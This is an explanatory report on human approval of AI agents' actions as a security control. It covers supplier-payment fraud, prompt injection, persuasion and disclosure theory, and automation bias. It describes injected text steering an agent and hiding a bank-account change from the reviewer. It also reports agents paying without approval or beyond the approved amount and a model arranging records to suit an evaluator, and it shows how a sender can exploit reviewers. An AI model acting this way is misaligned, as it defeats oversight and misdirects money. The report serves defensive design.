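# Human review as a security control: how AI output shapes what reviewers see, and what makes their confirmation stronger

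## What is human review meant to stop, and through what steps does it work?

In human review, a person must examine an AI system's output or proposed action and accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Review has become the usual safeguard for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as files, email, web pages and commands. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes it as a premise on which AI governance depends. In May 2026, cyber-security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued their first joint guidance on agents (Crowell & Moring, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026). The agencies want human approval to stay in place for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. An organisation that follows this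 advice is using review as a security control, a measure that people rely on to prevent, detect or limit harm, including deliberate harm. Having to guard against deliberate harm makes the reviewer's job much harder than catching mistakes alone.

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to screen its supplier payments. The agent opens each emailed invoice and matches it to a supplier and a purchase order. It then pauses and sends a clerk an approval prompt, a message asking a person to allow the agent's next action. In this case, the agent proposes to pay Northgate Packaging $18,400 for invoice 2217 and adds that the amount matches the purchase order. The clerk approves the payment, but the invoice lists a new bank account, which was announced two days earlier in an email that Northgate did not send.

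The Northgate case is invented, but it shows an ordinary type of fraud called business email compromise, in which criminals use a hijacked or imitated email account to redirect a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts 2025 losses from it at $3 billion. The agent is ordinary too. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a product that watches a mailbox for PDF invoices and extracts the amounts and line items. It looks for the supplier first by registration number, then by similarity of name and address, then by an AI search of past transactions. It then drafts a purchase invoice and explains its suggestions. A person must approve the draft before anything enters the books.

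### The path from the facts to the payment

Between the true state of affairs and the money leaving the bank lie several steps, and different parties control them.

| Step | In the Northgate case | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | What the company owes Northgate, and who owns the new account | Northgate, its bank and the fraudster |
| Evidence collected | The invoice, the emails, the supplier record, the purchase order | The agent, which chooses what to open, and anyone who can send mail to the inbox |
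| Selection and summary | The agent keeps the amount and the match, and drops the change of account | The agent |
| Screen | A name, a sum, a reason and two buttons | The software's designers fix the layout; the agent fills in the text |
| Judgement | The clerk reads, perhaps looks further, and decides | The clerk, within the time and authority the employer allows |
| Action executed | The bank transfer | The payment software, and the agent too if it holds permission to pay |

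The clerk controls one row of the six. The agent has a hand in four.

Companies can change where the clerk's information comes from. The prompt could show the account number directly from the supplier record instead of from the agent's text, along with the date of the last change. The clerk could call Northgate on the number in the original contract. Either would give the clerk independent evidence, meaning information about the case that the system under review did not write or select and cannot alter. The supplier record counts only if the agent cannot edit it. A line stating that the new account number came from Tuesday's email would add provenance, the record of where information came from and what has happened to it since. Microsoft points out that if a company does not give suppliers the address its payables agent monitors, employees see the invoices first and can spot fraud before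 the agent processes anything.

### Three sources of harm

An agent can propose a harmful payment by mistake. In *Bank-World*, a benchmark of 50 tasks at two simulated banks, Rupawalla (2026) asked four current models to credit a customer for returned goods. In 27 of 32 attempts, the model subtracted the processing fees from the credit and then charged the same fees again. Most of those attempts left the customer $344.20 short. Both postings remained on the account, so anyone who added them up could have found the error.

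An outsider can also steer an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that it follows the text as an instruction. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has already allowed the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name raises no suspicion. The action is forbidden because of where the file's contents came from, several steps earlier, but an ordinary approval prompt covers only the next step. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, and distinguish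 it from a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which a reviewer could recognise from the request alone.

An attacker can also try to deceive the reviewer. The invoice from the false Northgate might include a line telling the agent to treat the new account as verified and to leave the change out of its summary. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people respond to compromised agents, calls attacks that turn an agent against its own user "agent-mediated deception". These attacks are dangerous partly because a clerk who might well distrust an email from an unknown sender may trust a summary from the company's own software.

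Finally, the system may itself mislead the reviewer, with no outsider involved, by misdescribing what it did, or why, in a way that makes approval more likely. The joint guidance lists "emergent or deceptive behaviour" among the risks of agents. An episode from the development of *Bank-World* suggests how such behaviour might begin. A Gemini model considered posting a single credit of $204, reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one", and posted $121 and $83 instead. The customer received the right sum and nobody was misled, but the agent had arranged the record to suit an evaluator it imagined, and an agent with something to hide could use the same skill.

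An injected instruction or the system's own misleading conduct can cause a bad payment and also shape the summary that the clerk reads, so a more thorough manipulation leaves fewer signs of a problem in the prompt. An honest error can also affect the summary, since an agent that misreads an account number will repeat the mistake there. But an honest error obscures the line that would reveal the problem only by chance, whereas an attacker who knows that a clerk will look has every reason to alter that line.

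Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, which predates AI agents, treats the person in a secure system as the receiver of a communication. It calls anything that keeps the message from arriving as the sender intended "interference". Its examples include malicious web servers that made browsers display the padlock icon when there was no secure session. In that case, the attacker interfered with communication between a trustworthy sender and the user. When an agent is steered or misleading, the sender itself is untrustworthy, so delivering its message intact does not protect the reviewer.

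### The chance that review stops a harmful action

For a harmful payment to fail because of what the clerk saw, four things have to happen in order. The telling evidence must reach the screen, the clerk must notice it and grasp what it means, the clerk must then refuse, and the refusal must govern what the software executes. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having gone well, so they multiply:

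P(stopped) = P(evidence reaches the screen) × P(clerk notices, if it is there) × P(clerk refuses, having noticed) × P(refusal governs, once given)

If the four probabilities were, for illustration, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, then 50 of 100 harmful payments would arrive with the telling evidence on the screen. The clerk would notice it in 30 of those and refuse 27, and the refusal would hold in about 26. The product is 0.2565, so roughly three in four harmful payments would go through, even though none of the four probabilities looks very bad on its own.

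If the injected text keeps the change of account off the prompt and the clerk has nowhere else to look, the first number is zero. Training the clerk or encouraging refusals would raise other numbers, but the product would still be zero.

An average of 0.5 can also combine two different situations. Suppose the evidence reaches the screen in 90% of cases where the agent makes an ordinary mistake, but in only 10% of cases where an outsider steers it. With equal numbers of each and the other factors unchanged, review still stops 26% overall, but it stops 46% of the ordinary mistakes and only 5% of the attacks. Attackers choose which kind of case they present. A company that tests its clerks only on the agent's ordinary mistakes will measure the 46% rate and miss the 5% rate for attacks.

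Several writers have made similar lists. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power over it, epistemic access to the situation (enough knowledge of the risk and of what would avert it), self-control, and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers the evidence on the screen and the clerk's grasp of it. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, which a dull job can destroy, and to carry out a decision once made. Intentions matter mostly for refusal. A clerk who has noticed the new account may approve anyway because the supplier is threatening to stop deliveries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) contains a blunter version, in which the person in the workflow may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check,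 or lack the authority to stop anything.

Noticing takes several steps. In Cranor's scheme, the receiver has to switch attention to a message, keep it there long enough to take the message in, understand it, and know what to do about it. If the clerk reads the account line four times in five, and sees what it implies in three-quarters of those cases, these two steps alone reduce the chance of noticing to the 0.6 given earlier.

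A reviewer's refusal has no effect if the control they use isn't connected to the system. Sterz and colleagues call such controls pseudo-options and give a broken stop button as one example. A less obvious version occurs when an agent acts without the approval it needs or departs from its terms. In nine of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent had to obtain approval through a queue before moving money, and each approval covered one particular action and amount. Agents executed such an action in 255 attempts and broke the rule in 41 of them. In 31 the agent acted without prior approval, in five it paid more than the approved amount, and in five it paid $20.47 less. In one attempt, Gemini read that its revised request was still pending, then transferred $51,800 when the approver had authorised $43,650. The rate varied a lot by model, with violations in 17 of 64 attempts for Gemini and none of 67 for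 Grok.

In most of these cases the agent did not wait for a decision, so 41 in 255 is not an estimate of how often agents override a refusal. The cases do show that the agents were able to pay regardless of what the approver did. Software between the agent and the bank can prevent this. Hossain and colleagues describe an execution gate that ties each approval to the exact details the person reviewed, and they propose that the system check again if those details change. With such a gate, the last factor depends on the gate rather than on the agent's good behaviour.

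### Errors of omission and commission, and two approval rates

Research on automation distinguishes two ways the clerk can fail. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, the agent raises no alarm about the new account, so the clerk does not compare account numbers, as they would have done before the agent was introduced. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice despite available contrary evidence. The clerk makes this error by approving a payment because the agent recommends it and reports the bank details as verified, even though Northgate's old account number is in a column on the same screen. Both errors stem from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other information. Experimenters have studied this bias for decades.

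A failed review doesn't always mean the reviewer is to blame. If the change of account never appeared on the screen and the clerk had no other source, the payment still goes out, but it would be odd to call this bias, because the clerk weighed all the available information.

The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that reviewers approve, such as harmful payments that a clerk lets through. A clerk could get a perfect score of zero by refusing every payment, but the company would then pay none of its suppliers. Hossain and colleagues therefore also report the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless proposals that reviewers approve. The four-factor product leaves out some of the frauds a clerk stops, because it counts only refusals based on evidence the clerk noticed. A nervous clerk will also stop some frauds by luck, and the legitimate approval rate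 shows how often that clerk refuses harmless payments too.

Review can block many more honest payments than fraudulent ones, because most payments are honest. Suppose five of 1,000 proposed payments are harmful. A clerk who approves 95% of the harmless ones and 73% of the harmful ones (the rate in the worked example) refuses about 50 honest invoices and one or two fraudulent ones. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on the size of the frauds and how quickly someone can clear the 50 honest invoices.

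The unsafe approval rate also measures only the clerk's decision, not whether the payment goes out. In the worked example the rate is 73%, but 74% of harmful payments go out because some are paid despite being refused. The gap could be far wider with an agent that pays before anyone answers.

### Before, during and after

Review in the strict sense happens before the action, though monitoring and audit are often called review too. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a paper on testing agents, sets out a distinction common in writing on oversight between a human in the loop, who intervenes inside the decision cycle, and a human on the loop, who monitors the system's behaviour and steps in when needed. In an audit, someone examines what the system has already done. Microsoft's payables agent has a form of all three: a person approves the draft, can stop the agent partway through a task, and can afterwards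 open a timeline of its steps.

Review beforehand, monitoring and audit protect against different things. Only review beforehand can stop the first bad payment. Monitoring helps when harm builds up over many actions. A supervisor who sees something odd in the third transfer of a batch of fifty can halt the other forty-seven, but a single transfer may finish before anyone has looked at it. An audit can't prevent harm in the case it examines, though it may help recover some of the loss. For example, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) can alert banks to a fraudulent transaction, and the banks can freeze the money if the case meets certain criteria.

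Audit has the advantage of time over the clerk at the prompt. Within a few weeks the real Northgate will call to ask where its $18,400 is, and that call is strong independent evidence. To trace the fault, the auditor also needs an action log, which is a record of the agent's actions made by the surrounding software rather than by the agent. Notes that an agent can edit are a poor substitute. In one of Rupawalla's equipment-financing tasks, the models replaced an existing review note in 31 of 32 attempts, deleting its statement that the supporting papers were already attached for a colleague's decision.

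## Can a perfectly careful reviewer catch what the system withholds?

Even a clerk at the approval prompt who never tires, never skims and weighs every word correctly can decide only on what the agent has put on the screen. Information theory describes the limits on what anyone can learn from a report. The economics of persuasion and disclosure deals with a further problem, that the report may be written to bring about a particular decision.

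### The limit set by the report

If the agent produces the same prompt for a genuine payment to Northgate Packaging and for one redirected to a fraudster's account, the clerk has no basis for treating them differently. Whether the clerk approves both, refuses both or tosses a coin, each payment has the same chance of approval. Over many such pairs, the unsafe approval rate equals the legitimate approval rate, so the review does no better than refusing payments at random.

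The data-processing inequality puts this in general form. Write X for the true state of the case, R for the agent's report and D for the clerk's decision. If the case affects the decision only by way of the report, then

I(X; D) ≤ I(X; R)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, no amount of work on a report can extract information about the case that the report does not carry. A careful clerk uses more of what is there than a careless one, and that is all care can do.

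The limit also applies when only some attacks change what the reviewer sees. If the change of bank account appears on the screen in only 10% of attacks, as in the earlier example, and the other prompts look exactly like ordinary ones, a clerk who approves every ordinary prompt will approve at least 90% of the attacks. To reduce that to 45%, the clerk would have to refuse half of all ordinary payments too.

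A clerk who remembers Northgate's old account number, or who phones the supplier, has another source of facts and is no longer limited to what the report reveals. Questioning the agent is less dependable. Its answers become part of R, so they help only if they vary with the facts. If the agent gives the same reassurance in both cases, the clerk learns nothing from it. A second AI model that reads only the first one's report has the same limit as a clerk who reads only that report.

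Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, applied the inequality to AI assistants that agree to follow a procedure and then take a shortcut. Nine people read only the text from 29 matched pairs of sessions with models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and judged whether the assistant had done as instructed. In 15 cases it had, and the majority of raters recognised none of them. Scoring from logs of the assistant's tool calls was at least 95% accurate. The experiment does not fully support Shin's conclusion that no reader could reliably recover the truth from the text. Guessing among the three categories would have found about five of the 15. Six language models that judged the same texts averaged 40–53%, against about 33% for guessing, so the text probably carried some information that the human raters missed. These raters were some way below the limit that the inequality sets on what readers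 can learn.

### How a sender can steer a rational reviewer

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied how a sender can influence a rational receiver by designing the information the receiver gets, even when the receiver knows this. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena and which tests to run, and must report the outcome honestly. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent, despite knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

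The same arithmetic applies to approvals. Suppose 60 of every 100 proposals are safe, and the reviewer approves a proposal when at least 80% confident that it is safe. The sender, which might be a misaligned agent or an attacker who controls the agent's reports, wants as many approvals as possible. With no report, the reviewer is only 60% confident in each proposal and refuses them all. With complete reports, the reviewer approves the 60 safe proposals. The sender can get more approvals by marking all 60 safe proposals "recommended" along with 15 of the 40 harmful ones. Of those 75, 80% are safe, so the reviewer approves them all. The legitimate approval rate is 100% and the unsafe approval rate is 37.5%. If the sender recommended a sixteenth harmful proposal, the reviewer's confidence would fall to 79% and the reviewer would approve nothing.

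Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the only constraint the receiver's rationality places on the sender is that the receiver's beliefs after the various reports must average to their initial belief. Here the reviewer is 80% confident that there is no harm three-quarters of the time and certain of harm the rest of the time, which averages to 60% confidence that there is no harm.

The reviewer gains nothing from this. Requiring 80% confidence means treating a wrong approval as four times as bad as a right one is good. Sixty right approvals add 60 units and 15 wrong ones subtract 60, so the reviewer ends up as well off as if they had refused everything unread. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, prove a related result for many judgements at once. In their model, an AI system observes a string of ones and zeros. Its objective is to make a human guess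 "one" as often as possible, while the human tries to guess correctly. If the digits are independent, the human does no better with the system's optimal reports than without them. If the digits are correlated, the human can gain, but never by more than half. A six-digit example in the paper yields a gain of about 26%.

A company that audited only the reviewer's refusals would find no errors and miss the scheme, because all 25 proposals the reviewer turns down are harmful.

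But approval work seldom starts from 60%. Suppose 99% of proposals are safe and the reviewer approves any proposal they are at least 95% sure is safe. This reviewer would approve everything without a report, so an informative report could only reduce approvals. The sender does best by attaching "checked, no issues found" to every proposal, and the reviewer approves them all, including the harmful ones. Each approval was still the right decision given the information available.

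Both cases follow from one expression. If p is the share of proposals that are safe and t is the reviewer's threshold, the largest share of harmful proposals that the sender can get approved is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − t)/t

or 100%, if the expression comes to more than that. Raising the safe share from 60% to 75% while keeping the 80% threshold doubles the sender's maximum from 37.5% to 75%. An agent's good record therefore makes it easier to get the remaining harmful proposals past a rational reviewer. Higher stakes work in the other direction. With 60% safe and a 95% threshold, the sender can get only about 8% of harmful proposals approved.

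The model assumes that the sender commits to a reporting rule, that the receiver knows the rule, and that the sender cannot doctor the result afterwards. A deployed agent comes fairly close to committing to a rule, since the same AI model and instructions handle thousands of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender who cannot commit gains no more than one who can, so 75% is the highest approval rate the sender can get from a reviewer who reasons correctly about the sender. That limit does not protect a reviewer who is wrong about the rule. If months of honest reports have taught a clerk that "recommended" means 99% safe, the clerk will go on approving recommended payments when an injected instruction changes what the word means.

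### When silence gives the secret away

In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached a much more hopeful conclusion about a different kind of sender, one that must tell the truth but may withhold some of it.

Suppose an agent scores each payment from 1 to 5 for how well it checks out, with all five scores equally common. It can show the true score or leave the space blank, and it chooses whichever makes the payment look better to the reviewer. If it always left the space blank, the reviewer would assume the average, 3, so the agent would do better to show a 4 or a 5. Blanks would then stand only for 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so the agent would show a 3 as well. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so it would also show a 2. A blank can now mean only a 1, and the reviewer knows every score. Economists call this unravelling. Likewise, a clerk who knew that the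 agent had compared Northgate's account numbers, and could have shown the result, would take a missing result to mean a mismatch.

The argument depends on several conditions that AI review often doesn't meet. One is that the sender cannot lie. Agents write summaries in free text, so an injected instruction can make an agent falsely write that the bank details are verified. The condition does hold for items the agent cannot falsify, such as an account number that the payment software copies from the supplier record.

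The reviewer must also know what the agent could have shown, because a missing comparison is weaker evidence of fraud when the agent makes fewer comparisons. Suppose 90 of 100 payments are safe, and the reviewer approves a payment only if it is at least 80% likely to be safe. The agent compares account numbers in 70% of cases, shows the matches, and withholds the mismatches, all of which are frauds. The reviewer then sees no comparison for 37 payments: 30 that the agent never checked and seven mismatches. Only 27 of the 37, or 73%, are safe, so the reviewer refuses them all, which stops all ten frauds but also blocks 27 honest invoices. If the agent instead compares account numbers in only 20% of cases, the reviewer sees no comparison for 82 payments. Of these, 72, or 88%, are safe, so the reviewer approves them all, including the ten frauds.

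A reviewer can infer that omitted information is unfavorable only if including it would also have had no downside. Summaries have to be short, so an agent that has read forty emails will leave most of them out, and the reviewer can't assume that every omitted email contains something unfavorable.

Finally, to infer anything from silence, the reviewer has to know which outcome the sender wants. An agent that wants approval will hide bad news, but one that has merely misread an invoice is hiding nothing, so its silence isn't evidence about the payment. A clerk whose agent is usually honest and occasionally hijacked can't tell whether it was hijacked when it sent the prompt.

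Even if all of these conditions held, a sender could disclose only what it had found out. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a sender who openly chooses how much to investigate and then discloses as much of the findings as it likes, in a form the receiver can verify. The possible outcomes are the same as in their main model. The sender in the approval example can still get 75% of proposals approved by running a check too crude to separate 15 of the harmful proposals from the 60 safe ones, then disclosing the full result. Kamenica (2019), in a review of the field, suggests that this equivalence may not be especially important, because the version with commitment describes most real institutions better. The equivalence seems more important for agents, because they often decide for themselves which files to open.

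### Do people discount for what is missing?

Both theories assume a reader who draws the right conclusion from what a sender leaves out. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm that chooses which features of a case a person sees, and it allows for both sophisticated and naive readers. In experiments, many people are naive.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling directly in a simple game where senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Unravelling should have made withholding pointless, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information, at least without repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and they withheld more when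 they expected to gain more from it. An attacker who studied a company's clerks might similarly learn how they respond to missing information.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) removed the strategic sender and told participants exactly how the selection worked. A computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised source then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding others at random if there were fewer than three, and withheld the rest. Participants had to pass a test on these rules before starting.

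In one task the first number was 150, and participants who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110 from the source. The two missing numbers therefore had to be below 100, and the possible values in that range average 70. The correct estimate is 110, while the four visible numbers average 130. The 74 participants in this condition estimated 119 on average. A control group of 38 had the same information but saw a 70 on the screen in place of each hidden number, and they estimated 110 on average.

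Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the answer that ignores the hidden numbers. Across eight tasks, the first group scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher on average than the control group. Participants were split, however, and for 60% of them the most typical score was exactly 0 or exactly 1.

The hidden numbers apparently did not come to mind, especially when participants were busy with the visible ones. The arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since almost 80% answered correctly when Enke asked them directly what numbers above or below 100 would average. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced mean neglect from 0.5 to 0.3 and median neglect from 0.5 to 0.1. Harder calculations increased neglect even when the missing numbers were no harder to infer.

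Feedback on six earlier tasks made no difference in Enke's experiment, whereas Jin and colleagues limit their finding to people without repeated feedback. Six tasks may be too few, or people may learn to distrust a person who profits from silence more easily than they learn to distrust a mechanical filter. Selection neglect also appears outside number puzzles. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong evidence of it in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes, and it was worse when the others were more sophisticated.

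Enke's participants knew the selection rule and how many numbers were missing, which gave them an advantage over most reviewers of AI agents. The Northgate clerk knows neither and may wait weeks to find out that a payment was fraudulent. But a clerk who sees the same form every day may learn to notice an empty line that someone new to a laboratory task would miss.

### What an approval screen would need

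Required fields can make omissions visible. The payment form could have one line for the account number on the invoice and another for the number in the supplier record, with "not checked" as a permitted entry. This would help the clerk in roughly the way the extra 70s helped Enke's control group, whose answers were close to correct. Clerks could instead be trained to notice omissions, much as a VoxEU column recommends helping customers to "understand the sound of silence". Enke's results favour the form, since the hint removed only part of the neglect. But the fields must hold something the agent cannot invent, or it could fill them with false entries and still mislead the clerk.

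The company also needs a known list of evidence the agent must collect. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention a precedent in medicine, where major journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A duty to disclose is weaker. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to hand over material evidence favourable to the accused, but the prosecutor in the example obeys that rule and still gets convictions in 60% of cases by choosing what to investigate. An agent instructed to report everything it finds can likewise choose what to look for. A fixed set of checks before each payment, with an action log to confirm which files the agent opened, would prevent this for the items on the list, and an attacker would have to look for something that isn't on it.

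Independent evidence changes the data-processing limit because the clerk's decision can draw on the combined information in the report and that evidence. A second AI agent may or may not provide such evidence. Yachbes and Tardos describe work by Collina and colleagues on people who consult several agents with different biases. In that work, competition among the agents can serve the person about as well as a perfectly aligned agent would, if some blend of the agents' goals is close to the person's own. This condition isn't met when both agents' goals favor approval.

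The benefit of an outside source also depends on whether the agent can adapt to it. In the case with 60 safe proposals in 100, a bank check that exposes half of the harmful proposals and never flags a safe one reduces harmful approvals from 15 to about seven or eight if the agent's recommendations stay the same. But an agent that adapts to the check can recommend 30 harmful proposals instead of 15. The check exposes 15 of them, leaving 15 among the 60 safe ones. The reviewer is again exactly 80% confident that each remaining proposal is safe, and approves them all. Against this agent, the check reduces harmful approvals only if it exposes more than 62.5% of harmful proposals. If it exposes 80%, at most eight get through.

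When 99% of proposals are safe and the threshold is 95%, the sender cannot adapt this way. It could already get every harmful proposal approved by sending an empty report, so a check that exposes half of them halves the number approved.

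## Why do people accept an automated aid's errors?

A clerk can also miss a new account number that is plainly on the screen. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators in industrial plants, explained why such lapses should be expected in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Companies had brought in computers because computers controlled the process better than people did, and then asked people to check the computers' work. The operators had to watch for hours while almost nothing happened, which nobody can do attentively for long. When the automation failed, they had to take over in the hardest conditions, with skills that had faded from lack of use.

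Bainbridge reasoned from what psychologists already knew about attention and skill. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, working with NASA, began counting the errors people make with an automated aid.

### Students and pilots

For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly eight short flights on a basic simulator. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. For half of the students, an automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. The other half had only the map and the gauges.

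The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and recommended the wrong response to another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in either way and told them that the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). A writer on cockpit safety thought this gap should set off "alarm bells" (*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, Aviation Today, 2000). The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations (65%). Only one of them followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six. This figure for commission errors has no comparison group, because the other students had no recommendations to follow.

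The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it estimated 81% on average, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain their errors. They still relied on it to monitor for events. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 more students. Those told that they could check the aid's recommendations against the instruments made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of six. Those told that they must check made 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group, also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, made 2.59. None of this training reduced omission errors. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation nor adding a second crew member affected either kind of error. Omission errors probably persisted partly because a rule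 to verify recommendations gives people nothing to act on when no recommendation appears.

Professional pilots made these errors too. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, put pilots of computerised "glass cockpit" aircraft through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so a reviewer's account of what they checked may be unreliable.

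Accountability worked better on students. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Perhaps the pilots, who are responsible for passengers every working day, had little to gain from a further reminder. The pilots' result also doesn't establish cause and effect, since careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable.

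### Attention moves away from an aid that works

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed these findings in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and gave attention the central role in explaining them. A person with several tasks has to divide their attention among them. Each time they check the aid and find it correct, they have taken time from another task for no benefit, so they check less. Because the aid seldom fails, checking less rarely causes a visible problem. Nothing prompts them to check more again, so their attention is elsewhere when the aid does fail.

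Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of this account in 1993. People flew a simulator while automation monitored the engines. They caught far fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied between high and low. The problem largely disappeared when watching the automation was their only task.

Reviewers can also look at the right information without paying attention to it. A clerk may open the supplier record and look at the old account number, but not notice that it differs from the one on the invoice. A log of the screens the clerk opened would still show a completed check.

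Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The attention account may explain why. In most practice with a reliable aid, not checking does no harm, so people learn that they can skip the check. Instructions add knowledge, but the students in the simulator already knew that the aid could fail. Still, Skitka's training on the two kinds of error cut commission errors by about a third.

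Another set of Skitka's experiments supports the idea that people go wrong mainly by failing to look. In one scenario, students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. In one version, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges showed nothing wrong. In another, the gauges indicated overheating while the computer reported that all was well. The students learned how reliable each source was, then chose which to follow. The average was 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), so people had no general preference for the computer when both sources were in front of them.

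Participants did lean towards whichever source recommended taking action. The average was 0.36 when the computer recommended the shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. An approval prompt nearly always recommends an action, so this preference could favour the agent. But the preference depends on the risks. In a similar scenario about a car with possible engine trouble, people no longer preferred stopping when they would have to stop in a dangerous neighbourhood.

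In *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity*, a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera point out that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and suggest that the difficulty of verifying the aid's output may be responsible. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more as checking gets harder. A reviewer can compare two account numbers in seconds, but checking whether an agent has read a forty-page contract correctly may require reading the contract, in which case the agent hasn't saved the reviewer any work.

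Medicine has many tasks of this second sort. In a 2012 systematic review, Goddard and colleagues listed inexperience, workload, trust in the system and interface design among the factors that might make clinicians more prone to the bias. They proposed measuring it by "negative consultations", in which a clinician has the right answer, consults the system and changes to a wrong one. This happened in 6–11% of cases across the medical studies they reviewed.

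### Doctors with bad advice

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

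*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the results by experience. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for the moderately experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the very experienced. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

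The fall of 60 percentage points for the inexperienced group overstates the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice, because the higher figures come from images with correct suggestions, which presumably helped. The radiologists did not read the same images unaided. Sánchez adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of real systems. The high error rate may not exaggerate the bias, though, because rarer errors could be even harder to catch if reviewers check less carefully when an aid seldom fails.

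A smaller mammography study, which Sánchez also describes, does include an unaided comparison. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. For cancers the system failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the system and 39% with it. The cases deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic. But the pattern is the same as with the unannounced events in the flight simulator, this time among professional cancer screeners.

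Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found much milder results in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone, then two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. Overall, the AI made the experts more accurate. The rate of negative consultations, in which wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement, was about 7%. A time limit did not make these more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

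The 7% is not comparable with the mammography figures. It counts only cases in which an expert was right alone and then followed the AI into error, whereas the mammography study counted every wrong answer on a misleading case, including those the reader would have gotten wrong anyway. The pathologists also had a slight advantage over most reviewers because they had already judged each image once without help.

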